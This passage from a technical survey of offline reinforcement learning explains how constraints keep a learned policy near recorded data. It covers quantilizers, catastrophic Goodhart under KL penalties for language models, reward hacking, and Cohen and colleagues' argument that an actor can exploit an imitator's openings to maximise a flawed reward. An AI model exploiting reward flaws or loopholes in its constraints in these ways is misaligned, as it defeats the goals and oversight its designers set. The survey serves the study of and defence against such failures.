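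A network that is too flexible causes the opposite problem. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, consider data in which every state appears only once, as is nearly always the case for a robot with continuous measurements. Each state then has only one recorded action and no others to compare it with, so a network that can fit every example gives that action a probability of 1, whatever its weight. Kozakowski and colleagues prove that AWR then clones the data, including the bad actions.

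They confirmed this with a game in which the player flips bits from 0 to 1. With many bits, states almost never repeat. AWR began to do worse at eight bits, and with 20 to 30 it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. Their own method still did well with 30. It samples several actions in each state and weights them by a Q-function, so the critic again scores actions that weren't recorded there. In ordinary AWR, the weights can influence the actor only because the network treats similar states alike. How much the critic helps or harms the actor therefore depends on how the network generalizes as well as on λ.

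### Better critics or better use of them

If weighted regression limits how far the actor can exploit the critic's errors, it may also limit how much the actor can learn from the critic. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss. The study trained critics in three ways, including IQL and a one-step method, and then trained actors from each finished critic in three ways. The actors could not affect the critics, so any difference between actors with the same critic came from how they used it. The study covered eight environments, varied the amount of data for the critic and the actor separately, and took 15,488 training runs.

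The first type of actor used AWR's weighting. The second followed the critic's gradient towards higher scores, with a penalty for making the recorded actions unlikely, much as TD3+BC does. The third chose the action the critic scored highest among several imitated ones. The table shows some of the results with IQL's critic, averaged over the different amounts of data. Results are comparable only within a row.

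| Task | Weighted regression | Following the slope | Choosing among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large ant maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper, D4RL data | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Following the critic's gradient did at least as well as weighted regression in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic, if scores within 5 per cent of the best count as ties. In one maze task, weighted regression gained little from a critic trained on more data, whatever the temperature. Park and colleagues advise against using weighted regression at all.

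They offer three explanations. An actor that follows the critic's slope can move somewhat beyond the recorded actions, while weighted regression keeps it in their convex hull. A flexible network may also memorize the recorded actions regardless of their weights, as in the cloning result above. Finally, a few large weights can dominate the training, so the actor overfits. A standard way to measure this dominance is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the four-action example, the 100 recorded visits have an effective sample size of 70 at λ = 2, 25 at λ = 1 and fewer than 4 at λ = 0.5.

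The first explanation describes an advantage only if the critic is right just beyond the data. The gap was widest on data from exploratory policies, which try a broad range of actions and so leave fewer where the critic can be badly wrong. Park and colleagues also report each method's best setting for each amount of data, which they found by running the actors. In the dial version of the four-action example, an actor that follows the slope ends up at D if the weight on the critic is too high, while weighted regression never goes beyond C. The benchmark result therefore shows that weighted regression doesn't make full use of a good critic, but it is little help in judging which method is safer when nobody can test the actor before using it.

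*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the exponential weights of weighted regression but changes which actions the actor copies. A second policy looks for a better action in a small neighbourhood of each recorded one, and the actor learns to copy that action. The actor can then choose better actions than any in the data, but the critic has to be accurate throughout each neighbourhood.

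Lin and colleagues, whose critic chooses among an imitator's proposals, provide evidence that in-sample critics are useful even without weighted regression. IQL's critic reached an average success rate of 68.5 per cent, compared with about 61.5 per cent for a plain Q-learning critic. The plain critic did better on the puzzles and in one of the two mazes. Lin and colleagues attribute this to IQL's expectile, which softens the maximum and so also weakens the signal from rare but truly successful continuations. The same softening keeps V̂ at 6.80 instead of 9 in the example.

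### States that nobody recorded

All of these methods restrict the actor's choice of action in states that appear in the data. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that offline policies are unstable because they end up in states outside the data.

To test how much this matters, Park and colleagues trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training it online, comparing its actions with an expert's throughout. They measured the error in the training states, in other states from the same dataset, and in states the actor itself visited. In many tasks, online training reduced the error in the visited states and left the other two flat. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. The researchers conclude that offline methods may already learn about as well as they can in familiar states and mostly fail in unfamiliar ones, which supports Fujimoto and Gu's suspicion.

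One remedy is to collect broader data. In two environments, noisier demonstrations that covered more states generally produced better actors than cleaner ones that covered fewer. Another is to use the critic during operation, shifting each action slightly in the direction that raises its score. This takes one extra line of code and improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks, but it also loosens the restriction to recorded actions in the states that the data cover least. The critic's slope was apparently good enough in these simulations, but it may not be in other tasks.

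*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for adapting the actor using only recorded actions. At regular intervals during an episode, the method searches the original dataset for recordings that start near the robot's current state, keeps those that the critic predicts will lead to the goal, and briefly retrains the actor on them. The average success rate rose from 39 to 61 per cent with an IQL critic and an actor that follows the critic's slope, and from 22 to 56 per cent for a plain imitator.

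These gains required no new data, which complicates Park and colleagues' conclusion. If further training on old recordings from nearby states improves an actor this much, it had not learned all it could about those states from the data. Some of the problem that seems to come from unfamiliar states may instead come from failing to fit one network to many goals at once.

Choosing nearby recordings at random helped only slightly, so most of the benefit depends on the critic's estimates of which ones lead to the goal. In one ant maze, Bagatella and colleagues found that these estimates were inaccurate over more than about 200 steps, and the method performed poorly when it retrained the actor too rarely.

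## How much error can the actor still exploit inside the support?

A perfectly enforced support constraint rules out D in the four-action example but may leave C, which the critic overrates by 7. How much damage C can do depends on what else limits the actor. A useful measure is the gap between the value the critic predicts for an actor π and the value the actor really gets:

gap = Σ π(a|s) [Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)]

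The critic is exact on A and B, so the gap for any actor within the support is 7 times its probability of taking C. The behaviour policy β takes C with probability 0.02, so its gap is 0.14.

### Four limits on a single decision

If the support is the only restriction, the actor can put all its probability on the supported action with the largest error, so the gap can be as large as that error, 7.

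A density-ratio cap requires π(a|s) ≤ cβ(a|s) for every action. Each action then contributes at most c times as much error as it does under β, so the gap is at most c times β's average absolute error. A cap of 1.5 gives a bound of 1.5 × 0.14 = 0.21. A cap of 50 gives a bound of 7, the same as support alone, because an actor that always takes C has a ratio of 50 and is still allowed. The bound uses absolute errors because signed errors can cancel. If the critic overrated one rare action by 7 and underrated another by 7, the average signed error could be zero, and the actor could still choose the overrated action.

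For a chi-squared limit, write the gap as an average under β of the density ratio times the error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average squared density ratio is 1 + χ², which gives the bound √((1 + χ²) × MSE) from the first section. Taking out β's own average error first gives a sharper version:

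gap ≤ average error under β + √(χ² × variance of the error under β)

In the example this comes to 0.14 + 0.98√χ².

The bound for a KL limit holds for every positive number t:

gap ≤ [KL + ln E_β exp(t × error)] / t

The exponential makes this bound very sensitive to large errors. If β produces huge errors often enough, the average of exp(t × error) is infinite for every t, and the bound gives no limit. The average is always finite when there are only a few actions, as here.

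We compare the four limits using the actor with the highest critic score under a cap of 1.5. This actor takes C with probability 0.03, B with 0.57 and A with 0.40, for a true value of 6.05. Its chi-squared divergence is 0.17 and its KL divergence is 0.08. The table shows the worst any actor could do within each limit.

| Limit | Highest chance of C | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.21 |
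| Chi-squared at most 0.17 | 7.7% | 0.54 |
| KL at most 0.08 | 9.8% | 0.69 |
| Support only | 100% | 7 |

The differences grow when the error is rarer and larger. Suppose β takes C once in 10,000 visits and the critic overrates it by 1,400, so the average error is still 0.14. The largest gap stays at 0.21 under the cap, but rises to 5.9 under the same chi-squared limit, about 27 under the same KL limit, and 1,400 under support alone.

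All these guarantees except the first depend on β's true error, which may not show up in the training data if C's two recorded outcomes were lucky. Fresh data from β would reveal the error, but slowly, because C is rare.

### How tight should the limit be?

A loose cap lets the actor exploit C, and a tight one keeps it from taking B often enough. In the example, the best cap is 2.5.

| Cap on the density ratio | Chance of C | Critic's estimate | True value |
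|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.84 | 5.70 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 6.26 | 6.05 |
| 2.5 | 5% | 7.10 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 20% | 7.40 | 6.00 |
| 50 | 100% | 9.00 | 2.00 |

A threshold of 0.05 does better still, because it leaves only A and B, so the actor picks B and gets 7. The gap is zero only because the critic happens to be right about B. An action with a probability of at least 0.05 can have an error of up to 0.14/0.05 = 2.8 without pushing the average error above 0.14, so the gap could have been as large as 2.8.

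The threshold also forbids C when C is good. If C were truly worth 9, the actor would still get 7, while an actor with a cap of 2.5 would get 7.10. More data wouldn't help, because the threshold depends on frequency. C would appear about 200 times in 10,000 recorded visits, which may be enough to establish its value, but the threshold would still forbid it. If β spread its choices evenly over 100 actions, a threshold of 0.05 would forbid all of them.

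### Quantilizers

Density-ratio caps have a counterpart in AI safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, which its researcher Jessica Taylor proposed for agents whose utility function omits something their operators care about. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm that the utility function misses is also at most 1/q times as high, or ten times for q = 0.1.

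With β as the base distribution and q = 0.4, the top 40 per cent consists of 2 per cent from C and 38 per cent from B. The quantilizer therefore chooses C 5 per cent of the time and B 95 per cent of the time, the same as the actor with a cap of 2.5.

Taylor proved two further results, which *When to use quantilization* restates. If we know only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution, a strategy's expected cost can be as high as that average times its largest density ratio, because the whole cost may come from the action with that ratio. Among strategies with the same cap on this ratio, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score. A penalty on improbable actions, such as SPOT's, gives no such guarantee, since the actor usually still chooses a single action.

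These results assume that all hidden effects are harmful. If some can be very beneficial, the harms and benefits may cancel out under the base distribution, and any change in the probabilities can stop them from cancelling. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only exact imitation has a guarantee in that case. If no hidden harm can exceed a small known amount, however, maximizing the score may be the better choice.

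### How well the data cover a policy

Offline reinforcement learning theory uses the same ratio to work out how much data an algorithm needs. A concentrability coefficient measures how much more often some state and action occur under a policy than in the data. Many earlier results required this ratio to be bounded for every policy. The example doesn't meet this requirement, because a policy that always takes D has an infinite ratio.

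In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) require only that the data cover the best policy. Here that policy always takes B, so its largest ratio, C*, is 2.63. They analyse a pessimistic algorithm that subtracts a margin from each action's average recorded return and picks the action with the highest result. The margin shrinks as the number of records grows. In a single state with N records, the algorithm's expected loss compared with the best action is of order √(C*/N), however badly the data cover the other actions.

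Suppose the algorithm subtracts a margin of 10/√n from the score of an action with n records. With 60 records of A, 38 of B and two of C, the scores fall from 5, 7 and 9 to 3.7, 5.4 and 1.9, and the algorithm picks B. C would overtake B with eight records if its average stayed at 9. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule allows the algorithm to choose a rare action once there is enough evidence for it.

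Huang and colleagues use a milder coefficient: the actor's average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ², instead of its largest. They also show that if the scores span a range R and the penalty has weight λ, a KL penalty can let the ratio grow to about exp(R/λ), while adding a chi-squared penalty limits it to about 1 + R/λ. At R/λ = 8, these values are roughly 3,000 and 9, ignoring constant factors.

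### When a KL limit guarantees nothing

Training a language model with a reward model usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty acts as β. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that when the reward is the sum of true utility and an error, what the penalty can guarantee depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

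A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law, in which the chance might fall as 1/x³, has a heavy one.

Their first theorem says that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct it, choose a high reward t and raise the total probability of all responses above t to c/t, scaling down the rest. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since a share c/t of the responses now earns more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

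(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

With the 1/x³ tail and c = 10, the divergence falls from about 0.15 at t = 1,000 to about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than c/t shrinks. With an exponential tail, P(reward > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows about as fast as t, so the divergence stays near 10.

If true utility has a light tail, a policy this close to the original model can't have much higher utility. The reward can therefore grow without limit while utility stays near its original level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

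If error and utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high utility as the penalty weakens. Suppose error and utility are independent normal variables with mean zero and the same spread. The average utility of responses with a given reward is then half that reward, so it is 5 at a reward of 10 and 10 at a reward of 20. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed instead, an extreme reward almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is almost no evidence of high utility.

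Light-tailed errors can still be exploited if they depend on utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except for responses with utility between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a variance of 4. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet selecting for ever higher rewards drives average utility back to zero, because the highest rewards come mostly from overrated mediocre responses. The error in the four-action example also depends on utility, since the critic's only error within the support is on the worst supported action.

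### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were close to normally distributed, so their tails looked light. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. One plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimator was consistent with a light one.

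Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a large KL divergence from Llama (13.35) and an average reward only about 0.02 higher.

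The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere. The experiments also measured rewards instead of errors, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. A model with a finite input length has only finitely many possible rewards, so strictly they can't have a heavy tail. The practical question is whether they follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. The independence assumption is probably false. Researchers had already observed overoptimization in language models, and because the tails they measured seemed light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors associated with low utility cause it.

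The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist within a small KL limit, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow. They think adjusting the penalty to hold divergence at a fixed target is more dangerous, because the actor may then gain reward by making its exploits more extreme instead of more frequent. Bounding the reward would prevent the catastrophic case, but it can distort the goal. For instance, a trading program with bounded rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

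### Many decisions in a row

Density ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. A cap of 1.5 at each step allows a ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, over 20 steps. If β would follow a plan once in 10,000 attempts, the actor could follow it a third of the time. Keeping the ratio for the whole plan at 1.5 would require a cap of 1.02 at each step, which is close to pure imitation. The same drift looks mild when measured by KL divergence, which adds the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. If the actor with the cap of 1.5 faced the four-action state 20 times, its KL divergence would total only 1.6.

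The factor of 3,300 matters when the harm comes from a whole sequence of actions, or when early actions determine which states come later. If each round of the four-action example is separate and the errors add up, the total gap over 20 rounds is at most 20 × 0.21 = 4.2. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes under a similar assumption, that a hidden penalty is added to the reward. It gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy with the best guarantee.

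Suppose a clinic's doctors raise a patient's dose at 30 per cent of visits and usually lower it again soon afterwards. If their choices at different visits were independent, ten increases in a row would occur about six times in a million. But each increase on its own is well above a support threshold of 0.05, so a policy based only on the latest visit could raise the dose all ten times. If the state includes the current dose, the policy soon reaches doses that no patient in the data received, where there are no recorded choices on which to base the constraint.

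When they introduced BEAR, Kumar and colleagues derived a bound on the total loss from a constraint over many steps. The expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

[γ/(1 − γ)²] × concentrability × error per update + [1/(1 − γ)] × value lost to the constraint

The last quantity is the most value that a single update can lose because the constraint forbids good actions. Raising the threshold ε tends to lower the concentrability but increase this lost value. At γ = 0.99, the product of concentrability and error is multiplied by 9,900, and the lost value by 100. Even with perfect coverage (a concentrability of 1), an error of 0.01 per update allows a worst-case loss of 99, though actual losses may be far smaller. For a support constraint, the upper bound on the concentrability also grows as the rarest state that the permitted actions can reach becomes rarer in the data. A minimum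 action probability therefore provides little assurance if the actions lead to states that β hardly ever visited.

### Steering back to familiar states

If an actor has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the recorded states at each step and never returns, it has a 63 per cent chance of being outside them after 100 steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways this can happen. The actor may take an unfamiliar action, a random transition or starting point may lie outside the data, or an outside force such as wind may push a robot off course. A perfect support constraint prevents only the first. Once outside, the actor may drift further away.

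SCAS trains the actor to return to familiar states. It adds random noise to a recorded state and uses a learned model of the environment to predict the state that the actor's action would lead to. Training moves this prediction towards the next state recorded in the data, with more weight on transitions that increase the estimated value. The actor therefore learns to favour familiar states with higher estimated values.

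Mao and colleagues compared 50,000 states visited by each of several trained actors with the states in a HalfCheetah dataset. Actors trained with CQL and TD3+BC often reached states outside the dataset that had very low value, while the SCAS actor stayed almost entirely within it. The table gives total scores on D4RL. SCAS used the same settings for every dataset.

| Method | 12 locomotion datasets | 6 maze datasets |
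|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 698.5 | 120.2 |
| CQL | 708.9 | 218.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 718.8 | 392.4 |
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 |

SCAS also lost less performance than CQL and TD3+BC when the researchers added noise to the robot's actions during operation. In another test, its critic's estimates stayed close to the actual returns, even though SCAS has no separate penalty on unfamiliar actions. Mao and colleagues prove that, in recorded states, the policy that best optimizes the SCAS training term alone stays within β's support. In a deterministic environment, this policy has the same form as in weighted regression, with an exponential weight on the value of the next state.

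Like weighted regression, SCAS gives too much weight to an overrated next state, even if that state is in the data. It also relies on the learned model just outside the recorded states, where that model may be wrong. The noise produces only states close to recorded ones, so the training helps less once a robot has drifted far from them.

### A budget for departures

Another way to keep deviations from accumulating is to limit how many the actor may make. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, observe that a few decisions often matter far more than the rest, although a uniform constraint restricts them all equally. Their method, BCOL, lets the actor depart from β at most B times in an episode and has it imitate β otherwise.

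The critic takes the remaining budget b as an extra input. In the next state s′, the actor can spend one departure on the highest-scoring action or follow β and keep its budget, so the Bellman target uses the better of the two:

r + γ max{max Q̂(s′, b − 1, a′), E_β Q̂(s′, b, a′)}

The inner maximum covers all actions a′, and E_β is the average over β's choices. When b is zero, only the second option remains. Liu and colleagues prove that these updates lead to the best policy within the budget if the calculations are exact. When running, the actor makes the same comparison at each step and uses its departures only in the states where they seem most valuable.

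On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the version of BCOL built on soft actor-critic scored a total of 746.0 with a budget of ten departures in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, compared with 713.0 for CQL and 692.4 for implicit Q-learning. With a budget of one departure, it still performed about as well as implicit Q-learning. On six maze datasets, with a budget of 50, BCOL scored 396.0 and implicit Q-learning 378.0. Performance fell when the actor used its departures at random moments, so planning when to use them mattered as well as the budget. Liu and colleagues take the strong results with tiny budgets as a sign that the locomotion datasets favour imitation, so other tasks may need many more departures.

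The budget limits how often the actor departs from β but not how far. In the four-action example, an actor allowed one departure would use it to choose D, because the critic's estimate for D is 15. Capping the density ratio at each departure would also limit how far the actor could depart. With a cap of 1.5 and three departures, the ratio for a whole episode could reach at most 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, however long the episode lasted, if the actor imitated β exactly at every other step.

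## Does staying near the data help when the reward or the data are wrong?

An actor can take C in the four-action example for three reasons. The critic may overestimate C's reward, as it does when C's two recorded outcomes were lucky. The reward may not match what people want. C might earn 9 every time but be worth only 2 to the people who set the task. Or the data may contain bad behaviour. If the behaviour policy β took C 60 per cent of the time and B only 2 per cent, an actor close to the data would take C often, and a support threshold of 0.05 would forbid B.

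The methods described so far were built for errors in the critic, which more data can reduce, but more data don't correct a wrong reward. With 10,000 recorded visits, 200 of them to C, a pessimistic margin of 10/√n takes only 0.7 off C's score of 9 and 0.2 off B's score of 7, so the algorithm picks C. A density-ratio cap of 2.5 still limits C's probability to 5 per cent, because the cap depends only on β.

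### Training on false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the reward is wrong. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. Three were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. The other two, ATAC and PSPI, are actor-critic methods whose critics give the actor's choices the lowest scores that still fit the recorded transitions.

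The table shows some of the results on the D4RL robots, all scored by the true reward. For Hopper, the researchers removed the recorded moments of falling from the datasets with false rewards, so one column gives results for the true reward with the same moments removed.

| Dataset | Method | True reward | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
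| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| | CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

Hopper's true reward function rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated version penalizes both. Yet on the medium data, ATAC did better with the negated reward than with the true one, and far better than plain imitation, which scored 53.3. With the negated reward, ATAC's robot stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data.

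CQL and IQL did badly with false rewards on Hopper's medium-replay data, but they did about as badly with the true reward once the falls were missing from the data. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without recorded endings. The failures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of false rewards.

The same pattern appeared in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each of 15 datasets held ten attempts by a scripted policy and 100 noisy variations on it. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and 92 per cent with the reward negated, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. IQL's success rate fell from 60 to 11 per cent when the reward was negated.

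For each dataset and each false reward, the researchers did use the true reward to choose among up to four settings of most algorithms, by running the trained policies and scoring them. Someone who had only the false reward couldn't have chosen the settings this way.

### Pessimism and the way people collect data

Li and colleagues attribute the results to the algorithm's pessimism combined with bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns very low value to any future that the data don't cover. It therefore behaves as if maximizing the given reward under the constraint that the actor stay within the data for the whole episode. They call this behavior the survival instinct.

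Suppose the negated reward gives Hopper −1 per step. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever has a value of −100. ATAC's settings allow the critic to assign a value as low as −200 to a future the data don't cover. When the falls are removed, the data no longer cover what happens after a fall, so the critic can rate falling below hopping even though every step of hopping has a negative reward.

This long-term constraint differs from choosing a familiar action at each step. Li and colleagues show this with a small grid containing a key and some lava, where recording stopped early whenever the agent touched the lava. An imitator did not reliably reach the key. A pessimistic planner reached it with each of the three false rewards, because only the recordings in which the agent ended up at the key continued indefinitely.

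When the reward is wrong, the constraint leads to good behaviour only if staying in the data requires it. Li and colleagues measure how strongly the data favour good behaviour by the most true return that an actor can lose by maximizing a false reward within the data. If the data contain only A and B, the worst false reward leads the actor to choose A, worth 5, over B, worth 7, so it loses 2. If the data also contain C, it can lose 5. Their main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data will lose at most slightly more than this measure, provided that the data cover the best policy.

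### When the effect fails

In Hopper's medium data, longer recordings have higher returns because a robot that falls collects no more reward. The medium-replay data come from many policies and include more ways to stay upright without getting far, and ATAC's score on them fell from 101.5 to 48.1 when the reward was negated. HalfCheetah never falls, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps and their length is unrelated to their quality. With false rewards, most of the algorithms did no better than imitation on HalfCheetah.

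How episode endings are treated also matters. If recorded falls stay in the data as final states, lying on the ground counts as staying within the data. In Meta-World, the researchers did the opposite and marked success as a final state in which the agent could remain. Otherwise, successful and failed episodes would have been the same length, and the bias would generally have disappeared.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found a similar split with advantage-weighted regression. When all rewards are set to zero, the method gives every recorded action the same weight, so it reduces to imitation. On HalfCheetah's medium data, zeroing the rewards barely lowered the return, from 4,096 to 3,898. In a medium-sized maze, where the recorded trajectories run between random goals, the return fell from 134.6 to 34.5, below the 44.8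 of a random policy.

The explanation also suggests that removing bad behaviour from the data could make an actor safer. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets by deleting every transition that incurred a safety cost. ATAC then stayed within the cost limit on nine of them. On the tasks that involve driving in circles, it exceeded the limit by up to six times. Deleting unsafe transitions doesn't ensure that the remaining ones connect into a safe route.

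### What a correct reward loses

When a false reward works, the information about good behaviour comes from the data. The people who collected the data stopped failed attempts, used competent policies or kept recording until the goal was reached. Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They give the example of social prejudice, which is hard to correct by relabelling the data with a different reward.

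These results also affect how to read the D4RL scores in earlier sections. If an algorithm scores 94.0 with no reward information, a score of 85 with the true reward is weak evidence that it can maximize rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on false rewards as a control.

A penalty for diverging from a safe policy discourages useful improvements as well as exploits. Suppose that under a flawed observed reward, the safe policy earns 10, a truly better policy earns 14, and a policy that exploits the flaw earns 30. Their divergences from the safe policy are 0, 2 and 4. If the penalty is λ times the divergence, the better policy beats the safe one only when λ is below 2 and beats the exploit only when λ is above 8, so no value of λ selects the better policy.

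*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) searched for a workable λ in four small grid environments, with ten training runs in each. With a KL penalty on the states and actions visited, one type of policy had a workable λ in every run of one environment and in no run of the other three. Another type had one in 40 per cent of the runs in one environment, 50 per cent in a second, and none in the other two. The rewards in these environments have known flaws, so the proportions don't carry over to ordinary tasks, but they show that careful tuning can't always solve the problem.

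Caution during offline training can also cause harm later. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), language models trained offline with a stronger penalty for change did more reward hacking in later online training. The measured damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 at low, middle and high penalty strength. The proposed explanation is that the strong penalty narrowed the range of the models' responses and pushed them outside the data the reward model was trained on.

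### Corrupted recordings

Researchers have studied faulty data mainly by corrupting good datasets. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30 per cent of the transitions. Imitation lost 0.4 per cent of its performance on average. IQL withstood noise in everything except the next states, while the diversified ensemble of An and colleagues, which relies on disagreement between critics, lost much more performance.

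Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resistance to bad data mostly to its weighted copying of actions in the dataset, since the actor never searches for the action the critic scores highest. Noise in the next states does more harm because it occasionally produces extreme Bellman targets. They reduced this harm by replacing the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors.

They also proved a bound on IQL's loss from corruption, proportional to √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total corruption and N the number of transitions. The bound shrinks with more data only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't shrink when a fixed share of the data is corrupted to the same degree. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, reach a similar limit for an adversary who can rewrite a fraction of the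 recorded episodes. In their best guarantee for data that cover only one good policy, the loss due to corruption grows with the square root of that fraction, so it doubles when the fraction rises from 1 to 4 per cent.

Practical methods have improved since. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trains networks so that their loss stays low when their weights change slightly. With 30 per cent of the data corrupted, this raised IQL's average score on three robots from 34.5 to 44.4. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repair the dataset before training. Neither approach addresses accurate recordings of people doing the wrong thing, because these show no sign of corruption.

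### When the actor stays close to an imitator

The argument so far assumes that the constraint refers to β itself, but in practice it usually refers to a learned imitation, β̂. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit relative to β̂ can fail even if β is completely trustworthy.

Training an imitator β̂ makes KL(β‖β̂) small, so β̂ gives enough probability to everything β does, but it may also give some probability to actions β never takes. Suppose β never takes action D, but β̂ gives it a probability of 0.001 and scales down the rest. An actor that takes D 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows β̂, has a KL divergence of only 0.014 from β̂ but an infinite divergence from β.

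Cohen and colleagues then explain why a careful imitator has to leave such openings. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which mixes all computable hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it, and loses weight when it predicts the data badly. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and add the clause "after event E, do X instead". If E has never happened, both versions have made identical predictions, so the data can't favour either. The imitator must still give X some probability after E.
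2. The actor can take advantage of that probability. If the clause adds 20 bits, the altered hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. Switching to X then costs about 20 × ln 2 = 14 in KL divergence. Once the actor has switched, its behaviour is what the altered hypothesis predicts, so continuing costs almost nothing more.
3. X can be "choose whatever maximizes the reward". This is a short program even if the resulting behaviour is elaborate.
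4. Because the imitator favours short programs, it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour of this kind in new situations.

By their theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward with a bounded KL divergence. The bound depends on how simple the event and the reward are, and on the length of the program for one further number. It doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data or how long the actor continues afterwards. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The KL divergence that can safely be allowed therefore hardly grows.

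The result matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues assume that it is when the reward is flawed and the actor is capable. The result holds for bounded rewards, unlike Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors, so capping the reward does not solve the problem. A support threshold on β̂ would block a single very improbable step, but it would not block a series of individually common steps that leads to the same behaviour, as in the clinic example.

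### The silent teacher

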